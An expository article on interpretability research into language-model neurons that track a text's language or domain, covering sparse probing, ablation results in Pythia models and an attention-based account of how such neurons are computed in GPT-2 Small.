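# Context neurons for language and domain, and the n-gram circuits that depend on them

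## Neurons, n-grams and the language of a text

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The likely next piece depends on the kind of text as well as on the last word. In English, "die" is a verb, and "of" or "in" may well follow it. In German, it is a definite article, a form of "the", and a noun or an adjective usually follows. A program that uses only the letters of the word cannot distinguish the two. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *The Pile* when they measured profanity in a large collection of text. Their profanity checker flagged the German article wherever it occurred, so they restricted the count to English sentences.

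Language models can distinguish between uses of the same word. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave the language model BERT sentences containing "die" and collected the vector that represented the word in each one. When plotted, the vectors formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports three individual neurons that respond to "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not to the English word. This requires some part of the model to detect which language the text is in.

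A context neuron is active on most tokens of one kind of text, such as German or code in the programming language Go, and mostly inactive elsewhere. The property itself ("this text is German") is called a context feature, as is a direction in the model's internal space that represents it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied one German neuron in a small model, Pythia 70M. Later in the model, they found units that continue certain n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), but only while the German neuron is active. They call an n-gram contextual if the model predicts its completion well only while the matching context neuron is active. For example, if a model predicts a particular German noun after "die" only under that condition, "die" and the noun form a contextual bigram. A bigram is an n-gram of two tokens, and a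 trigram is an n-gram of three.

### From tokens to predictions

Tokens are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the Pythia models. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one splits into several. Even a missing space can split a word. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without it (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Pythia's vocabulary comes from mostly English text, so many German words split, and much of predicting German is finishing words that have already begun.

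At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts out representing the token alone. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

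Two kinds of component do the processing. Attention moves information between positions: it takes something from the stream at earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current one. Without attention, no position could carry any trace of the language of the surrounding text. The second component is the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each position separately. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. For a residual stream $h$, neuron $i$ has the activation

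$$a_i = \sigma\left(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\right)$$

and adds $a_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Here $\gamma$ normalises the vector, the input weights $w_i^{\text{in}}$ fix which direction the neuron responds to, and the bias $b_i$ sets how strong the match must be. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ (in Pythia a function called GELU) stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and roughly equals its input for large positive ones. The output weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$ fix what later layers receive.

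The nonlinearity lets a neuron detect combinations. Let $x$ be the strength of the information, brought over by attention, that the previous token was "social", and let $y$ be the strength of the information that the current token is "security". A neuron that computes $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ detects the bigram "social security", because it outputs 1 when both strengths are 1 and 0 when only one of the words is present.

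After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits $z_v$ and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is zero when $p = 1$.

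We can now calculate how much the missing context adds to the loss. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers, which sees only the current token, can do no better than reproduce bigram statistics. After "die" it would output a fixed blend of German and English continuations. Suppose a token is always followed by one word in German and another in English, and 1 in 100 of its occurrences is German. The best fixed blend gives the German continuation a probability of 0.01. The loss is then $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ at every German occurrence and about 0.01 at every English one, which averages to 0.056. Knowing the language would bring all of these to zero. This is a very large gain on German text but a small one in the average loss over all text, which is what training lowers.

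### More n-grams than neurons

A neuron can detect "social security", but a model has too few neurons to have one for each n-gram. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^2$ = 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams, while Pythia 70M has 12,288 MLP neurons. Almost none of those combinations occur in real text, but even if only one bigram in 100,000 were worth detecting, there would be 25,000 of them, about twice the number of neurons.

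In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M that is active on "factors" in "prime factors" and also on the string "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that mixes broader properties, responding to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To separate such mixtures, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

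The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

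When two directions overlap, they interfere, so an input that contains one feature looks as if it also contains a little of the other. This seldom matters when the features are rare, and a nonlinearity can filter out a small false signal.

Toy networks are very different from language models, and a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Their example is a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.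 If it is on in two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

The evidence for n-grams is more direct. In one layer of a Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many other inputs. Each responds more strongly to some other input, so none identifies the phrase alone. But their other triggers differ, and the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

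### Why a language might get a neuron of its own

Gurnee and colleagues argue that n-grams suit this kind of sharing unusually well and that context features suit it badly. Their argument depends on splitting interference into two cases. Let features A and B be either present or absent, with directions of length 1 and an overlap (dot product) of $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Measured along A's direction, the signal is

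- 1 when only A is present,
- $c$ when only B is present,
- $1+c$ when both are.

If the two features never occur together, any threshold between $c$ and 1 separates them, and a neuron's nonlinearity can easily provide one. This is alternating interference. If both can occur at once, the model has to give the same answer for A at 1 and $1+c$, but a different answer at $c$. This is simultaneous interference, which is much harder to undo with a function like GELU, because its output keeps rising as a positive input grows. Rarity helps here too. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.001$, that is about 1 position in 500 compared with 1 in a million.

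N-grams are the extreme case. Only one bigram can end at a given token, so two bigrams never interfere simultaneously. Bigrams are also simple to detect, because the previous and current tokens are enough to determine whether a bigram such as "social security" is present.

A language differs in nearly every respect. Few single tokens prove that a text is French, so the model combines many small hints into something closer to a graded estimate than a yes or no. Overlap harms graded quantities more, because a small true value looks the same as interference from a large unrelated one. Toy networks that store graded features tend to fit no more than five into two dimensions. Networks that store yes-or-no features fit considerably more, although the features in that experiment were also mutually exclusive, which makes the comparison less clear. A context feature also stays active for a whole stretch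 of text, so "this is German" is present at the same positions as every German n-gram, and any overlap between them would cause interference while both are active. The feature is also important, because an error in it affects predictions throughout a document, while a missed bigram affects one or two tokens. In the toy networks, the important features were the ones that received their own dimensions.

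One weakness of this argument is that different languages and domains also rarely occur together. A passage is rarely in both German and Go, so by the same reasoning as for n-grams, one neuron could represent both if another part of the model recorded which was present. Gurnee and colleagues describe such a scheme, in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. They also concede that even an important feature could share its neuron with rare features that never occur alongside it. The theory therefore makes dedicated context neurons plausible, but whether they exist has to be measured. Researchers still disagree about how useful single neurons are as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

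### Pythia and the Pile

Much of the measurement was done on one family of models, Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Its 16 open models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were released for research on how models develop. All were trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, and each has 154 published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Ten of these come from the first 512 steps, at doubling intervals, and the rest are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart. A researcher who finds a neuron in the finished model can check the earlier copies to see when it took on its role.

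Pythia 70M, the smallest, has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, which makes it small enough to test every neuron. In each Pythia layer, attention and the MLP process the same input in parallel, so neurons in the first layer receive only the current token and cannot respond to an n-gram or to the language of a passage. The German neuron is in the fourth layer, so two later layers can use its output.

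The training text is the Pile, 825 GiB of text that Gao and colleagues assembled from 22 sources. They did not filter out other languages, but by their rough automatic estimate 97.4% of it is English. The main deliberate source of other languages is EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, which makes up only 0.73% of the Pile. Computer code from GitHub makes up 7.59%, and background sections of US patents 3.65%. German is thus a small part of what Pythia 70M trained on, but Quirke and colleagues found that fixing this one neuron at its average value on English text raises the loss on German by more than 10%.

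A neuron with that much influence raises several questions. One is where it gets its information, since a single token like "die" does not settle the language. Attention can evidently gather the evidence early, because *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, that respond to broad properties of the surrounding text. Another question is whether the neuron simply raises the logits of common German tokens, determines which n-gram completions later neurons promote, or does both. The checkpoints also raise the question of how these components developed. The German neuron and the units that complete German n-grams make up a circuit, a set of components whose connections carry out one computation. Either part could have formed first, with or without a use for the other.

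## How neurons that track a language or domain were found

Even the smallest Pythia model has thousands of MLP neurons, and the one with 6.9 billion parameters has 524,288. Nobody can look through all their activations, so Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for neurons whose activity follows a known property of the text. Quirke and colleagues then used the same method to find the German neuron in Pythia 70M.

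Researchers found these neurons with sparse probing, a restricted form of an older technique called probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label, such as the language of a passage. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in that layer. A sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so a successful probe with $k=1$ identifies a single neuron that predicts the label.

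### Training a probe on a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues needed text with reliable labels. For human languages, they took 28,084 excerpts from EuroParl in Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. For programming languages, they took 5,397 files in nine languages, including Python, HTML and Go, from the GitHub part of the Pile. They labelled these with a program that recognises code, keeping only files that it classified with more than 90% confidence. For domains, they took 8,413 passages from nine of the Pile's sources, including Wikipedia and US patents, and used the source as the label.

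Each excerpt was about 512 tokens long. The EuroParl excerpts started at random points in the documents, because an opening often gives clues about the speaker's country. The first 50 tokens of code were ignored, because many files begin with a licence or other boilerplate. Ignoring them helped less with HTML and XML, which can contain plain text throughout, and the probes were least accurate on those two.

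Every label became a yes-or-no question, such as French against the other eight languages, so about one excerpt in nine was a positive example. For an excerpt of $T$ tokens, the input to the probe was each neuron's average activation:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}$$

Averaging helps because a neuron that tracks French may still be inactive on some French tokens, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If the researchers had sampled single tokens, they might have picked ones on which the neuron was inactive.

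The probe itself is a logistic regression. For a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons from one layer, it computes

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\bar a_i\right)}$$

where training fits the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. With one neuron this amounts to a threshold: if the neuron's average activation is on the right side of some value, the probe answers "French".

Choosing $S$ is harder than fitting the weights. A layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons, which form about 2.1 million pairs and more than $10^{21}$ sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods. The simplest scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activation on French excerpts and on all others, then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring neurons. The most thorough searches for the provably best set, but it is so slow that they limited it to 50 preselected neurons and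 one minute per run. The simple ranking did almost as well. Work on larger multilingual models has also used entropy measures, which pick out neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few languages.

### Precision, recall and F1

With one positive example in nine, accuracy is a poor measure of a probe. A classifier that never answers "French" is right 89% of the time and has found nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted true positives (TP, French passages that the probe calls French), false positives (FP, other passages that it calls French) and false negatives (FN, French passages that it misses). From these counts come three scores:

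$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of passages the probe labels "French" that are French, and recall is the share of French passages that the probe labels "French". F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Precision and recall can also show how a neuron fails to match a label. Suppose a neuron is active only on the four Romance languages in the EuroParl set, and each language has the same number of excerpts. As a detector of French, it has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron tracks something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. A neuron that is active only on French text about fishing quotas would have high precision but low recall.

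An F1 score means little without the share of positive examples. On balanced data, half German and half English, a classifier that always answers "German" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it already scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.67$$

With one positive example in nine, the same strategy scores 0.2, so the share of positive examples matters when comparing studies. Quirke and colleagues used 10,000 activations each from German and English text, so their cutoff of 0.85 for German neurons is less demanding than it looks.

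Neurons picked at random also score higher than one might expect. Gurnee and colleagues tested features that included grammar and facts about people as well as languages. Averaged over all their models and features, a random neuron from the best layer scored 0.57, the best single neuron 0.83, and the best eight together about 0.90. Many neurons evidently carry a little information about many properties, so a neuron's score is evidence that it tracks a particular property only if it is well above the random level.

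Researchers now use the same kind of test to judge sparse autoencoders, with dictionary features in place of neurons. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of these tests, includes 35 yes-or-no tasks, some of them on EuroParl languages and GitHub code. It averages activations over the text and ranks features by the difference in means, as in the original study. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the tests on one fixed autoencoder with different random seeds. When the probe could use only one feature, accuracy on the default five datasets had to differ by 0.035 between two single runs for the difference to be meaningful. A version with 113 datasets lowered this threshold to 0.004 and was the most reliable measure in the audit. The noise makes it hard to rank similar autoencoders, but it matters much less for a neuron that separates French from eight other languages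 almost perfectly.

### The French, Go and patent neurons

After using probe scores to identify promising neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on every token, without averaging, and compared the distributions inside and outside the context. They describe three neurons in detail, one for French, one for Go code and one for US patent office documents. Each neuron is active on most tokens in its own context and on few elsewhere. The researchers also show 21 other examples.

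Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token across contexts. The Go neuron, 1B.L6.N3108, is neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B (the seventh of 16 layers, since numbering starts at zero). Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the neuron is active on it only in Go. Since the token is identical in every language, the difference in activation must come from the surrounding code. A neuron that only detected words peculiar to Go could also have earned a good probe score, because such words raise the average over a Go file, but it would not distinguish one "return" from another. They suggest that one role of context neurons is to resolve such ambiguity, as with "die" in German and English.

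Most of the context neurons they found are in the middle layers. The sizes of the weights and biases suggest that superposition is much heavier in the first quarter of the layers. This division is hard to apply to Pythia 70M, which has only six layers. A quarter of that is one and a half layers, and the German neuron is only two layers after the polysemantic "factors" neuron. Half of such a small network can count as "early", depending on where one draws the line.

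The location of these neurons also depends on the model's design. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP within each layer, so even first-layer neurons can respond to the surrounding text. The finding that context neurons are in the middle layers therefore applies to Pythia and may not hold for language models in general. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) shows 30 more context neurons in GPT-2 models, so these neurons are not unique to Pythia. Many of the 30 are always active on non-English text.

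### Removing a neuron

A probe can show that a neuron's activity correlates with a label, but not that the rest of the model uses the neuron. In Pythia 70M, Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. They then fixed each neuron in turn at its average value on English text, and for most of them the loss did not noticeably change in either language. L3N669, the German neuron, had the largest effect on the loss on German text.

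Gurnee and colleagues used zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to 0 on every token and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured how much the loss rose on each kind of text. Zero is a natural choice for these neurons because, if a neuron is normally off outside French, zero ablation puts it in roughly that state on French text.

In the 70M model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, removing one neuron raised the loss on the neuron's context by 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed. If the loss is 2.5 before the removal, a rise of 8% takes it to 2.7, and the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability ($e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$). A rise of 0.2% takes the loss to 2.505, and the probability falls by about half a percent.

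The effect in the larger model is 40 times smaller, and that model has 43 times as many neurons. Two measurements are far too few to show that each neuron's importance shrinks in proportion to their number, and these two differ in more than model size. The study's further examples of language neurons come from the 70M model, those of code neurons from the 1B model, and those of neurons for data sources from the 6.9B model. The 0.2% therefore appears to belong to a neuron for a source such as US patents. Even if single neurons mattered equally in both models, the effect would probably be smaller for patents than for French, because a model that no longer detects a patent can still predict ordinary English, while one that no longer detects French may put probability on words of the wrong language.

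The training of the two models also differed. Gurnee and colleagues used the first version of Pythia (v0). Biderman and colleagues explain that the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) fell during training to 10% of its starting value in v0 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models. Biderman and colleagues removed this inconsistency when they retrained the whole suite, and they replaced the old version with the new one on March 31, 2023. Their own experiments gave similar results on the new models, but those experiments did not concern context neurons. The old models remain available for replication and are the better choice for examining the Go neuron, because retraining can give its role to a different neuron.

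If a fair comparison still showed a large fall, the most direct interpretation would be that the larger model does not depend on any one of the neurons tested. There could be several reasons for this.

One is duplication. If ten neurons track French, removing one leaves nine that still carry the information. Sparse probing is poorly suited to detecting duplicates because it searches for the smallest set of neurons sufficient to identify the language and may miss the rest. To list them all, researchers would have to remove each neuron they find from the candidates and repeat the search.

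Another is splitting, in which a larger model divides one neuron's role among several. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model may have one neuron for all of it, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A French neuron might similarly split into neurons for formal and conversational French, each of which would matter for only some French text. But some context features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and identifying programming languages generally takes fewer neurons as models grow. A single neuron can therefore be a better detector in a large model even though removing it does less damage.

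A third possibility is that other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B caused another attention layer to have a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in the final MLP layer after a single attention head was removed. This compensation was spread widely. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change. These experiments removed attention components, and it is an open question whether models also compensate for the loss of a context neuron. If they do, the 0.2% understates what the neuron normally contributes, because it measures only the effect that remains after compensation.

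These results don't support the conclusion that larger models rely less on knowing the language or the domain. Testing that would require removing the information itself, wherever it is stored. A simpler experiment would ablate the best French neuron at every model size, and then the best ten or hundred together. If the damage grew steeply with the number of neurons ablated, duplication or splitting would be the likely explanation.

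### Whether the neurons are monosemantic

As far as Gurnee and colleagues can tell, the context neurons are monosemantic, but they say this is extremely difficult to prove. There are some exceptions. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, and the French neuron is active in non-French text on French names and other tokens closely associated with France.

Both exceptions make some sense if the neurons serve prediction. A comment in a Go file is mostly English prose, so knowing Go syntax does little to help predict its next word. The remaining pieces of a French surname follow French spelling even in an English sentence. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see the exceptions as consistent with the neurons' main role. But if so, "French text" only approximately describes what the French neuron detects, and it is less clear which observations would count against that description. A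 human label can fit a monosemantic neuron imperfectly because the neuron may respond to one coherent property that people have no word for.

Unrelated triggers would be more damaging, and rare ones are easy to miss. If a trigger occurs at random about once in a billion tokens, the chance that a sample of $n$ tokens does not contain it is $e^{-n/10^9}$. That is 74% for 300 million tokens and less than 0.01% for 10 billion. The EuroParl set has only about 14 million. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues did not see the "factors" neuron respond to "Schönhe" in the 300 million tokens they first examined, and found the response only in the larger sample of 10 billion. To look for rare triggers of the French neuron, they recommend inspecting its strongest activations in kinds of text where little French should occur.

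A high F1 score can hide even common exceptions if the test data contain few of them. For example, a neuron that is active on all German passages and 1% of English ones has a precision of 0.99 on balanced data. In a collection with 199 English passages for every German one, about two English passages activate the neuron for each German one, and precision falls to 0.33. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem when they probed for the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the others were section headings, which were very rare in the test data because the negative examples were a random selection of other tokens. This neuron could simply be described as one for titles and headings, but the score alone could not have distinguished it from a neuron with two unrelated functions.

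The negative examples also limit the language results. The probes had to distinguish French from eight other languages, which did not include Catalan or Romanian, so a neuron that also responded to those two would have scored just as highly. All the passages came from parliamentary proceedings and were similar in style and subject. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might therefore have picked up a style or topic, and a neuron for French political speech would look like a neuron for French in general.

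Averaging a neuron's activations can obscure what it detects. A neuron with an activation of 4 on one French token in five and 0 on the others has an average of 0.8, the same as a neuron with an activation of 0.8 on every token. If the tokens that activate the first neuron are nouns, it detects French nouns, and the probe cannot distinguish it from a neuron that detects French. Gurnee and colleagues resolved this ambiguity for the neurons whose activations they examined on individual tokens, but any other neuron selected by its average still needs the same check.

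## How a neuron can tell which language it is reading

A context neuron such as the one for Go gets its information about the surrounding text from attention. To detect the language, it is enough for attention to average evidence from many earlier tokens and for the neuron to compare that average with a threshold.

### Averaging the evidence

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. At the current position, each head gives every position $i$ so far a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head converts the token $x_i$ into a vector $v(x_i)$ and adds the weighted average of these vectors to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation and everything else in the stream, a neuron with input weights $w^{\text{in}}$ and bias $b$ then receives

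$$b+\sum_i \alpha_i\, e(x_i),\qquad e(t)=w^{\text{in}}\cdot v(t).$$

The number $e(t)$ is the evidence that token $t$ provides. For a German neuron it should be positive for "und", negative for "the", and close to zero for "in", which is common in both languages.

In this invented example, every word is one token. The head gives each of the last ten tokens a weight of 0.1. Near the start of a text, where there are fewer than ten tokens, the remaining weight goes to an opening marker that provides no evidence. The bias is −1, so the neuron becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds 1. The text is "in der Stadt und auf der Straße" ("in the city and on the street").

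| Token | Evidence | Weighted sum so far | Neuron's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| der | +3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Stadt | +2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| und | +4 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| auf | +3 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| der | +3 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Straße | +2 | 1.7 | +0.7 |

The neuron becomes active at the fifth word. If the next word is "die", with evidence of +3, the sum rises to 2.0 and the neuron stays active. In the English words "the old and the sick may die", "the" and "and" each count −4 and the other words before "die" count −2. The sum is −1.8 before "die" and −1.5 after it, far below the threshold. "Die" adds 0.3 in both cases, but the neuron is active on it only in the first.

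Even a German phrase can be too short to activate the neuron. In an English essay, "Sturm und Drang" might contribute 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is not enough even if the other seven tokens are neutral. The disadvantage is that the neuron responds late when the language changes. If English tokens average −3 and German ones +2.5, the neuron becomes active only after eight German tokens. A head that averages over more tokens filters out more noise but takes longer to respond.

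This calculation resembles a standard method of classifying text, naive Bayes. It treats the tokens as independent once the language is known, and adds up how strongly each one favours German over English:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{German}\mid x)}{P(\text{English}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{German})}{P(\text{English})}+\sum_i\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{German})}{P(x_i\mid\text{English})}$$

The first term on the right acts as the neuron's bias. If 1 passage in 100 is German and the rest are English, a word 200 times as common in German as in English raises the odds of German only to about 2 to 1. One token is therefore weak evidence for a rare language, even when it is typical of that language.

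Attention averages the evidence from each token because its weights sum to 1, whereas naive Bayes adds it up. As a result, 500 German tokens produce no stronger a signal than 50. This matters little for a neuron that only has to pass a threshold.

### Separating position from content

Alex Gibson looked for this mechanism in GPT-2 Small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*. The difficulty is that an attention weight depends on both what a token is and where it is. A head first computes a score for each position, then turns the scores into weights by softmax, the same exponentiation and division that turns logits into probabilities. GPT-2 adds a vector for the position to the vector for the token, so the score is roughly a sum of a part for position and a part for content. Exponentiating a sum gives a product, which leads to

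$$\alpha_i=\frac{\text{pos}_i\; f(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j\; f(x_j)}.$$

Here $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight that position $i$ would receive if every token were identical, and $f(x_i)$ is a factor that depends on the token $x_i$. Both also depend on the current token and its position, which Gibson holds fixed.

The split is only approximate because GPT-2 divides each combined vector by its length before attention, and that length depends on token and position together. Gibson replaces the exact length with estimates, which work because token and position vectors are nearly at right angles and the length of the position vectors changes slowly from one position to the next. Gibson measured the error on 100 web texts as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate attention weights. It was typically 0.05, meaning the approximation moves about 5% of a head's attention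 to different positions.

The 12 heads in the first layer have three kinds of positional pattern. Some concentrate on nearby tokens, some attend roughly uniformly to the whole text, and some have attention that decays slowly with distance. An earlier post by Gibson, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, connects these patterns to different tasks. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, which suits them to detecting n-grams. Attention in heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 decays over about 50 tokens, which suits them to detecting context.

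### Why a broad head acts like a fixed average

The denominator of the formula is still a problem. It includes every token in the text, so the weight of "und" depends on all the words around it, and "und" has no fixed evidence value. But the denominator is itself an average of $f$ over the text, and an average over many tokens varies little. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, its variance is

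$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j \text{pos}_j\, f(x_j)\Big)=\operatorname{Var}(f)\sum_j \text{pos}_j^2.$$

For a head that spreads its attention evenly over $m$ tokens, the last sum is $m\times(1/m)^2=1/m$. If $f$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for a head that covers 50 tokens and 0.22 for one that covers five. The local heads also have a more variable $f$, which makes their denominators even less stable.

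Words in real text are not independent, so the argument needs checking. Gibson measured the denominators of the six broad heads on 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the current token. Each head's denominators cluster around a central value. Heads 0, 6 and 8 vary the most because their attention depends on the share of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

With the denominators treated as constants $D_h$, the six heads can be combined, because their positional patterns are almost the same. Apart from a nearly constant scaling factor, their joint contribution to the input of neuron $j$ is

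$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c_j(x_i),\qquad c_j(t)=\sum_{h\in\{0,2,6,8,9,10\}}\frac{f_h(t)\;\,w_j^{\text{in}}\cdot v_h(t)}{D_h}.$$

This has the same form as the invented example, with $c_j(t)$ as the evidence from token $t$ and $\text{pos}_i$ as a weight that fades over about 50 tokens. Gibson calls it the contextual circuit. Word order matters only in that recent tokens count for more, and a token's neighbours do not change what it contributes. If the approximation is accurate, these heads can distinguish two contexts only by how often different tokens occur in them. Closely related languages should therefore be harder to separate than German and English, because they share more of their most frequent tokens.

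The opening marker in the example has a counterpart in GPT-2. According to Gibson's earlier post, the broad heads give a lot of weight to the marker at the start of the sequence, which weakens their signal for about the first 50 tokens. The model also has the least evidence at that stage, so the weakening may partly serve the same purpose as a growing total in naive Bayes.

### Finding neurons from the weights

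The formula lets researchers search for context neurons without running the model on a large collection of text. The weights determine everything in it except the denominators, which depend on the statistics of real text. Gibson takes the denominators from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words. With the current token fixed as "the" and the position fixed halfway through the model's maximum context, Gibson computes $c_j(t)$ for every token in the vocabulary.

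Each neuron's score is its 20th-largest contribution in absolute value, so a neuron that reacts strongly to only a few odd tokens scores low. Gibson set the cutoff to keep at least 100 neurons, and a shorter account, *positional kernels of attention heads*, reports that a cutoff of 5.0 keeps about 100 of the layer's 3,072. Most of these neurons have recognisable lists of top tokens, such as "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies" for neuron 508, and "import", "struct" and "array" for neuron 1498.

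Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth English from American English. Its largest positive contributions include "British", "London", "£", "colour", "behaviour" and "whilst". Its most negative ones include "color", "behavior", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". Both lists matter equally, because British and American newspapers share most of their words and only the few that differ can separate the two. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for contexts that the text does not contain.

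Some of the evidence comes from how the tokenizer splits words. The fragments "recogn" and "organis" are on the positive list, while the whole words "recognize" and "organized" are on the negative one. This is probably because the American spelling "recognize" has its own token, while "recognise" splits into pieces, so the fragment is itself evidence of British spelling. Fragments of German words could provide similar evidence.

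Neuron 821 responds to a mix of language and topic. Its top tokens include the Spanish words "del", "que" and "por", but also "Mexico", "Barcelona", "pitcher" and "inning", so an English report about a Venezuelan baseball player might activate it as strongly as a Spanish sentence. Gibson used another language model, DeepSeek R1, to label the neurons. Its label for this one was "Latin American Culture and Locations", which seems more accurate than "Spanish". Gibson also told the model to leave out neurons dominated by "glitch tokens" (fragments that don't look like ordinary words), so the published list omits some of the messier neurons above the cutoff.

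A token list shows what activates a neuron, but not what the neuron's output does. Neuron 300 also detects British text and has nearly the same top tokens as neuron 704, but Gibson reported in an earlier post that their outputs point in opposite directions. The suggested explanation is that they partly cancel, which keeps their total output from growing too large. Removing only one of them could therefore give a misleading idea of how much the model uses the distinction between British and other text.

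### How accurate the approximation is

To test the formula, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and compared the predicted contribution of the six heads with the true one. The median correlation across the context neurons was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. With a correlation of 0.95, rescaling and shifting the predictions to fit would leave only about 10% unexplained, so some of the error is probably systematic. Gibson reports a small bias in some neurons but doesn't explain it.

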